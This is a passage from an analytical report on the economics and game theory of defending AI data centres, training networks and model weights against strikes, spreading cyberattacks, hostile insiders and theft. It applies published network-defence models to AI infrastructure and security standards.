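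The comparison leaves out how likely such a loss is. If protection costs 5% of a facility's value and a successful strike destroys 87%, the protection pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of that loss by about 6 percentage points over the facility's life. If it costs 10%, it has to lower the chance by about 11.5 points. Counting lost business would make both required reductions smaller. In late 2026, an operator near Moscow could easily conclude that the risk was high enough to justify the protection, but an operator in Ohio probably could not unless it expected a war or a terrorist campaign.

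Hardening looks easier to justify financially for AI data centres, where the chips cost more than the buildings. If the 5–10% applies to the buildings alone, Epoch AI's earlier figures imply that protection would cost about 2–4% of the combined total. If an attack would cause a loss of 87% of that total, protection would pay for itself by lowering the chance of that loss by about 2–4 percentage points.

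Spare capacity may cost even less if it already exists. Kommersant reports that operators can keep using the 10% of capacity that Putin's November decree makes them reserve, as long as they can free it within a day. Oleg Izumrudov, who heads an association of Russian data storage developers, told the paper that the requirement should not be a burden because about 30% of commercial data centre capacity already sits idle as a reserve.

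### When private owners decide

An owner's calculation also ignores the risk of diverting an attack to someone else's site. If a $500 million shield at one campus leads the attacker to strike a similar campus nearby, the owner has made a good investment but the country has gained almost nothing. A government should therefore judge protection by how much it lowers the worst loss an attacker could cause at any site. Bier and colleagues find that a defender does better with one central plan than with separate decisions for each location.

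When owners decide separately, they can spend too much or too little. In the three-site example, the owner of the largest site needs to spend only slightly more than 0.51 to make the second site the better target. The second owner then has a reason to spend more, and the two may keep outspending each other. Owners may also spend too little because they bear only part of the damage. If an attack stops a bank from taking payments, the bank's customers lose money too, and the data centre's owner may never have to compensate them.

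The second effect can be large. An owner that cares only about profit will spend until another dollar of protection saves a dollar of its own expected losses. With the exponential curve, an owner that bears a quarter of the total damage will stop spending when the chance of a successful attack is four times as high as it would be if the owner bore all the damage.

Governments can make owners spend more on protection, pay for it themselves, or do both. Brown and colleagues suggest subsidies, tax changes and regulation, or finding ways for protection to earn money in ordinary times. Spare transmission lines, for example, can also allow profitable trade in electricity. Russia has relied more on compulsion. The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* describes an August 2026 decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure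 if its operators fail to protect it adequately, including against drones. Even before the strikes on data centres, Prokopenko's *In Russia, Private Companies Have Been Left to Pick Up the Tab* (2026) described businesses having to bear the cost of Ukrainian drone attacks.

Governments can't require owners to buy defences that the law forbids. Aviation law generally bars private companies from jamming or shooting down drones without official permission, as Stokel-Walker notes, and some newer drones have no radio control signal to jam. Companies can build walls and keep spare capacity, but the state has to provide most air defence.

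Government subsidies should also go first to the sites and substations that an attacker would choose next, even if that means giving money to some of the richest companies in the world and nothing to their smaller competitors. Offering every data centre owner the same sum would repeat the equal-split plan, which left a worst-case loss of 71.7 in the three-site example when the same money could have reduced it to 47.0.

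## What networks result when builders expect attack

A developer that is still planning its sites can choose how to connect them as well as which ones to protect. Extra connections can sometimes replace walls and guards, because they help the sites that survive an attack keep working together. Economists and computer scientists study this choice with models in which a builder designs a network and an attacker inspects it, then hits the nodes whose loss does the most harm.

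### Six sites and one attack

Suppose a builder has six sites and expects an attacker to destroy one. After the attack, each group of sites that can still reach one another is worth the square of its size, so five connected sites are worth 25, while five isolated ones are worth 5 in total. The square reflects a common assumption about telecoms networks, known as Metcalfe's law, that each site benefits from every other site it can reach.

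A star connects all six sites with five links, one from a central hub to each outer site. A ring uses six. The table compares these and some other designs.

| Network | Links | Protected sites | Value after one attack | Value after two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Star | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Star with a protected hub | 5 | 1 | 25 | 16 |
| Ring | 6 | 0 | 25 | 8 |
| Every site linked to three others | 9 | 0 | 25 | 16 |
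| Star with every site protected | 5 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

If an attacker destroys the hub of the unprotected star, five isolated sites remain, and the builder has gained nothing from paying for five links. Protecting the hub raises the result to 25. The unprotected ring also keeps 25 but needs one more link, so protecting the star's hub is better if it costs less than that link.

The advantage of a protected hub is much larger if the attacker can strike twice. Two well-placed strikes cut the ring into two pairs, worth 8 in total. To keep 16 without protection, the builder would need nine links, four more than the star has, so protecting the hub is worthwhile if it costs no more than four links.

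Protecting all six sites keeps a value of 36, which is 11 more than protecting only the hub keeps after one attack. This requires protecting five more sites, so it is worthwhile if protection costs less than 2.2 per site. Protecting two to five sites would waste money, because the attacker would destroy an unprotected outer site and leave 25, the same as when only the hub is protected.

The unprotected star looks much better if the builder expects only accidents. A random failure misses the hub five times out of six, so the star keeps a value of 21.7 on average.

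The ranking also depends on what the attacker can reach. *Optimal design and defense of networks under link attacks* (Bravard, Charroin and Touati, 2016) studies an attacker who cuts links, as a saboteur of undersea cables would. One cut leaves all six sites of the ring connected, for a value of 36, but it disconnects one site of the star even if the hub is protected, which leaves a value of 26.

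### One protected hub, all or none

Dziubiński and Goyal (2012) proved general versions of these results in *Network Design and Defence*. In their model, the builder can connect *n* nodes in any way, paying *c*ₗ for each link and *c*_d for each node it protects. The attacker sees everything and removes up to *k* nodes. It can't remove a protected node, and an attack on an unprotected one always succeeds.

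They begin with a network that is worth 1 if all the surviving nodes are connected and nothing otherwise. If the attacker can remove at most *n* − 2 nodes, the best design is always one of three:

- a star with a protected hub, which has *n* − 1 links
- an unprotected network that stays connected after any *k* losses, which needs *n*(*k* + 1)/2 links, rounded up
- no links at all, if both of the others cost more than they are worth

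The protected star is cheaper than the unprotected network when

*c*_d < *c*ₗ × (⌈*n*(*k* − 1)/2⌉ + 1)

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For six nodes, the limit is the price of one link with one attack and four links with two, as in the example. For 100 nodes and five attacks it is 201 links. A large network facing a strong attacker therefore has most to gain from a hub that really is safe.

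Dziubiński and Goyal then assume that disconnected groups keep some value, and that a group's value rises more than in proportion to its size. The builder still protects no nodes, one node or all of them. The network is a star if the builder protects one node, and either empty or a tree (a connected network with the fewest possible links) if it protects all of them.

The proof explains why the builder protects either all of a star's outer nodes or none of them. Any network with a protected node can be rearranged as a star around that node without adding links or letting the attacker do more damage. The attacker removes unprotected outer nodes first. Each extra outer node that survives adds more value than the one before, but each costs the same to protect. If protecting one more outer node is worthwhile, protecting the next is worth even more, so the builder should protect them all.

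Without protection, the best network may be one that uses fewer links but lets an attack cut off some nodes. Dziubiński and Goyal give an example with 28 nodes and two attacks, in which each of 14 core nodes links to three other core nodes and one outer node. This takes 35 links, compared with 42 for a network that no two attacks can split. The attacker does best by destroying two core nodes, which also strands their two outer nodes and leaves about 86% of the value that the 42-link network would keep. For a narrow range of link prices, the 35-link network is better than both the 42-link network and having no links.

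These results assume that protection never fails. Dziubiński and Goyal could not solve the general case without this assumption, but they worked through an example with six nodes and two attacks, in which an attack on a protected node succeeds with probability π. A star with a protected hub stays connected with probability 1 − π. If the builder protects two hubs and links both to each of the other four nodes, the attacker has to destroy both hubs, and the probability rises to 1 − π². If protection fails 20% of the time, the second hub raises the probability from 80% to 96% but requires one more protected node and three more links. A builder that doubts its defences should therefore consider adding a second hub before spending more on the first.

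### Attacks that spread

A missile destroys one site, but a computer worm can use the links between sites to reach the rest. In Goyal and Vigier (2014), *Attack, defence and contagion in networks*, the attack spreads in this way. Their main theorem appears, with a sketch of the proof, in a survey of the field, Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier (2015), *Conflict and Networks*. The model works like this:

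1. The builder designs the network and divides *d* units of defence among the nodes.
2. The attacker sees the design and places *a* units of attack. An undefended node falls at once, along with every undefended node that the attack can reach without passing a defended one.
3. At a defended node, the two sides fight. If *aᵢ* units attack and *dᵢ* defend, the attacker wins with probability *aᵢ*^γ / (*aᵢ*^γ + *dᵢ*^γ), where γ sets how much the larger force is favoured.
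4. The loser's units disappear and the winner keeps its own. Attackers who win move on to another defended node, and the fighting continues until one side has no units left.

The theorem compares connected networks when *a* is a whole multiple of *d* and a group's value again rises more than in proportion to its size. For every γ, if the network is large enough, a star with all the defence at its hub is either the best design or within any chosen margin of the best. With squared values, the star is nearly the best.

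An example with 12 nodes and four units on each side shows why concentrating the defence works. With a single hub, the attacker uses its four units to take four outer nodes and then fights for the hub at even odds. Half the time the builder keeps eight nodes, worth 64, and otherwise it keeps nothing, so its average is 32.

Suppose the builder has two hubs instead, with two units of defence and five outer nodes each. The attacker takes two outer nodes on each side and fights at both hubs. Both hubs survive a quarter of the time and both fall a quarter of the time. In the remaining half, the attackers who won at one hub move on to the other and have an even chance of taking that too. The builder keeps eight nodes a quarter of the time, four a quarter of the time and none half the time. The average value is only 20, because the attacker can reuse the force that won the first fight, and half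 a network is worth only a quarter of the whole.

A defended hub does well in both models. When attacks don't spread, it connects the surviving nodes with the fewest links. When they do spread, it also blocks infection between outer nodes, which are connected only through the hub.

Without protection, the builder should add links in the model where attacks don't spread, but divide the network in the model where they do, because every extra link is another route for the attack. In the six-site example, a spreading attack would destroy all of an unprotected ring. Two separate groups of three would keep a value of 9, three pairs would keep 8, and six isolated sites would keep 5. Goyal and Vigier find that even with defences, several hubs or separate groups sometimes do better than a single star.

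### When the hub may be hostile

All of this assumes that the builder can trust a site it has protected. But an administrator may be working for a foreign state, or an altered chip may let an attacker past every defence. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (Janus, Skomra and Dziubiński, 2018) adds one node that secretly works for the attacker. Its protection is fake, and it passes an infection to all its neighbours. The attacker knows which node it is, but the builder doesn't and plans for the worst case. The attacker infects one node, and the infection spreads through unprotected nodes and the hostile one.

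A star with one protected hub is never the best design in this model. In the worst case the hub is the hostile node, and the attacker destroys the whole network through it. The builder would do better to spend nothing on protection and divide the network into groups of equal size.

Links are free in this model. If protection is cheap enough, the best design has a core of several protected nodes, all linked to one another, with the unprotected outer nodes divided evenly among them. A hostile core node takes down only itself and the outer nodes linked to it. The table gives the best designs for 12 nodes with squared values.

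| Cost of protecting one node | Best design | Value in the worst case, before protection costs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3.5 | All 12 protected | 121 |
| 3.5 to 9.5 | Core of six, each with one outer node | 100 |
| 9.5 to 11.25 | Core of four, each with two outer nodes | 81 |
| Over 11.25 | Two unprotected groups of six | 36 |

The core generally needs at least three nodes. If it has only two and one is hostile, the builder loses half the network, which is no better than having two unprotected halves. Two protected nodes can help in theory if the builder also has a separate unprotected group, but Janus and colleagues found no example with squared values in which this design was best. The smallest core in their published examples has four nodes.

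With only six sites, a core of three keeps a value of 16 in the worst case, whereas a single hub keeps nothing. Protecting all six sites keeps 25, and two unprotected groups of three keep 9 with no spending on protection. Whatever protection costs, one of these two options is better than the core of three, so a core of this kind is worthwhile only in a larger network.

The case against a single hub depends heavily on planning for the worst case. If each of the six sites were equally likely to be the hostile one, a single hub would keep 20.8 on average, while a core of three would keep 20.5 and have two more sites to protect. But an intelligence service would try hardest to recruit someone at the hub rather than choose a site at random.

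Suppose protection costs 1 per site and the chance that the hostile site is in the core is fixed, whatever the core's size. A single hub is best if that chance is below one in nine, two hubs are best between one in nine and one in seven, and three are best between one in seven and one in three. Above one in three, protecting every site is best. A second or third hub can therefore make sense even if a developer isn't sure that it has a traitor.

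### When each owner protects only itself

The builders discussed so far control the whole network, but many companies own the sites that AI depends on. *Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) models a network in which each node's owner chooses how much to spend on security. More spending makes the node more likely to be immune to an infection spreading through the network.

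If the infection starts at a random node and security is expensive, every owner spends too little. The shortfall is largest at gatekeepers, the nodes an infection must pass through to get from one part of the network to another. In a star of six unprotected sites, a random infection reaches all six. Making the hub immune would save about 5.2 sites on average, but the hub's owner would benefit only from saving its own. Owners also spend less when a gatekeeper already shields them, whereas the best plan for the whole network depends on how many others each node shields.

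When an attacker chooses a target, owners may spend too much on protection rather than too little, because each wants to send the attacker elsewhere. In Acemoglu and colleagues' example of two connected nodes, each owner chooses a 66% chance of immunity, although 63% would be best for the two together. Owners can overspend only if the attacker can aim precisely at low cost. If precise aiming is very expensive, the attack is close to random and owners again spend too little.

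de Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019) study a problem closer to the theft of weights. Their agents share secrets with their contacts, so a breach of one exposes information that belongs to others, much as a breach of a cloud company could expose a developer's model. They too find that agents always spend too little when attacks are random.

Separate owners can also settle on choices that are worse overall, as a model by Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal shows. Suppose the six-site star faces a spreading attack, each surviving site gets an equal share of its group's value, and protecting a site costs 3. The best plan protects only the hub, which leaves a total value of 25 − 3 = 22. But an outer site's owner who expects to be attacked would rather pay 3 than lose a share worth 5. The attacker then turns to another outer site, whose owner protects it for the same reason, and this continues until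 all six sites are protected and the total is 36 − 18 = 18.

A ring can fail in the opposite way. If no other site is protected, an owner who spends 3 on protection survives alone with a share worth 1. Nobody wants to go first, so the attacker destroys everything. But if all the other sites are protected, the last owner gains by protecting theirs too. The star avoids this deadlock because protecting the hub alone can save most of the network. According to Dziubiński and colleagues, a planner can reduce overspending by leaving some nodes disconnected and accepting their loss.

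Researchers disagree about how much harm results when owners make decisions separately, partly because their models give owners different choices. Dziubiński and Goyal (2017) model networks that already exist and find that leaving protection to individual nodes can do very great harm. In *Strategic Network Formation with Attack and Immunization*, Goyal, Jabbari and colleagues (2015) also let owners choose their links, and find much better results.

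In that model, each owner wants to be in the largest possible surviving group, so the owners' benefits add up to the same squared values as in the six-site example. An owner can pay for links to others and for perfect protection. The attacker then hits one node, and the attack spreads through any unprotected neighbours. The researchers look for equilibria, in which no owner can do better by changing only its own choices.

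Goyal and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with *n* ≥ 4 owners has at most 2*n* − 4 links. For six owners the limit is eight links, only three more than in a star, so fear of attack doesn't lead them to build huge numbers of spare connections. If the network has at least one link and one protected node, and the costs don't grow with its size, the owners' total benefit is close to the maximum of *n*². In an experiment, more than 100 people built a network that was close to an equilibrium.

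Two limits make this less reassuring for AI. First, a network with no links can also be an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the first to connect, and its total value is tiny. Second, the guarantee is only for large networks, so it is of very little use for a dozen data centre owners. The possible shortfall, as a share of the maximum, is an unknown constant times 1/∛*n*, which is 0.1 for a thousand nodes but 0.44 for a dozen.

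But a government may not have to pay for everyone's protection. Janus and colleagues show that if a planner chooses the links well, separate owners in a large network come close to the best result even when some nodes are hostile. In their design, each core node has so much to lose that its owner protects it voluntarily. For AI companies, this suggests that rules about who may connect to whom could partly replace subsidies.

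### Defences that can move

A hub is a good place to concentrate protection if that protection holds. *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games* (Aghajan, Paarporn and Marden, 2023) models a contest in which whichever side commits more to a node wins it. The defender keeps a link only if it wins the nodes at both ends. If each side has six units and must commit them in advance, the attacker, who wins ties, can take every link in a six-node star by putting all six on the hub. On a ring with six links, it can be sure of taking only two.

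The star's disadvantage disappears if both sides can vary their forces at random and need to stay within budget only on average. With average budgets of *X* for the defender and *Y* for the attacker, the defender's expected share of the links is:

- *X*/(4*Y*) if *X* is less than 2*Y*
- 1 − *Y*/*X* otherwise

The defender keeps a quarter of the links if its budget equals the attacker's, and half if its budget is twice the attacker's. These shares are the same for the star, the line, the ring with an even number of nodes, and any other bipartite network (one whose nodes divide into two sets with no links inside either set).

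To achieve this, the defender has to vary its deployment widely. When the budgets are equal, its best strategy is to deploy nothing half the time and anything up to four times its average budget otherwise. Fixed defences such as concrete walls can't be varied this way. A country with mobile air defences could do something similar on a smaller scale, but it could not deploy more batteries than it owns. For fixed defences, the result with committed forces is the better guide, and it gives a strong reason to avoid a hub whose walls an attacker can overwhelm.

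A star network is also hard for a roving security team to protect. *Connected Subgraph Defense Games* (Akrida, Deligkas and colleagues, 2019) models a defender that can check only a limited number of connected sites at a time. If the limit is two, every pair in a six-site star includes the hub, so the defender can check each of the five outer sites only one time in five. A line of six sites divides into three separate pairs, so the defender can check each site one time in three.

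### How far AI networks match the models

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, which has an especially reliable central synchroniser, comes closest to the star with a protected hub. Adding a spare synchroniser linked to every training site would turn it into the two-hub network that Dziubiński and Goyal recommend when protection is imperfect. But Google designed the system to cope with hardware failures, so the resemblance does not show that the company expected an attack.

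A hostile synchroniser would be more serious than a broken one, because it could send altered weights to every site. Following Janus and colleagues, a developer might divide the sites among several synchronisers. But this limits the damage only if the trustworthy synchronisers can recognise and reject bad updates from the hostile one. Their model assumes that protected nodes always stop an infection, and nobody has shown that trustworthy synchronisers could do this in training.

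The draft SL5 standard bans network links between weight enclaves, which would stop an intruder in one from moving directly to the next. This matches the advice for defending against attacks that spread. The standard's two-person rule resembles the defence against a hostile hub.

The chip supply chain has hubs, but its builders did not choose them as a defence. Companies rely on TSMC because leading-edge factories are extremely expensive and few firms can run them well. The models can't explain this concentration, but they suggest that TSMC's customers should care a great deal about how well it is protected.

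The predictions about separate owners also have some support. Two of the intruders who reached Anthropic's models or business systems in 2026 got in through a supplier's platform or software. Such a supplier is a gatekeeper in Acemoglu and colleagues' sense, and it probably bears only a small part of the harm from a breach. Two cases are too few to establish that suppliers in general spend too little on security, but they are a good argument for the security terms that the SL5 draft would put in supplier contracts.

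The assumption that a group's value rises with the square of its size is probably the worst fit for data centres. Those that answer customers' questions can work alone, so six are worth about six times as much as one, and a hub connecting them would add almost no value. If one site alone is worth 1 and a group's value rose with the power 1.2 of its size, five connected sites would be worth 6.9, only 1.9 more than five isolated ones. With the square, the difference is 20. The case for a protected hub is therefore much stronger for training across sites than for serving customers, but nobody has measured how the value of a joint training run depends on the number of sites that survive.

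Perfect protection against missiles is also unrealistic, even for a data centre under a mountain. The models with imperfect protection or contests are a better guide for sites above ground, and a single hub is less attractive in those models.

The models of design and defence count a node as lost only when an attacker destroys or captures it, so they leave out the theft of a copy. Suppose every site in the six-site star holds the weights and only the hub is protected. A thief can copy the weights from any of the five outer sites without disrupting the network. If the owner would lose 25 from the theft, protecting all five outer sites is worth up to 5 per site, compared with 2.2 when the owner fears only destruction. The owner could also keep the weights only at the hub and use the outer sites for work that doesn't need them. This would be cheaper to guard but would leave the weights exposed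 to a single strike.
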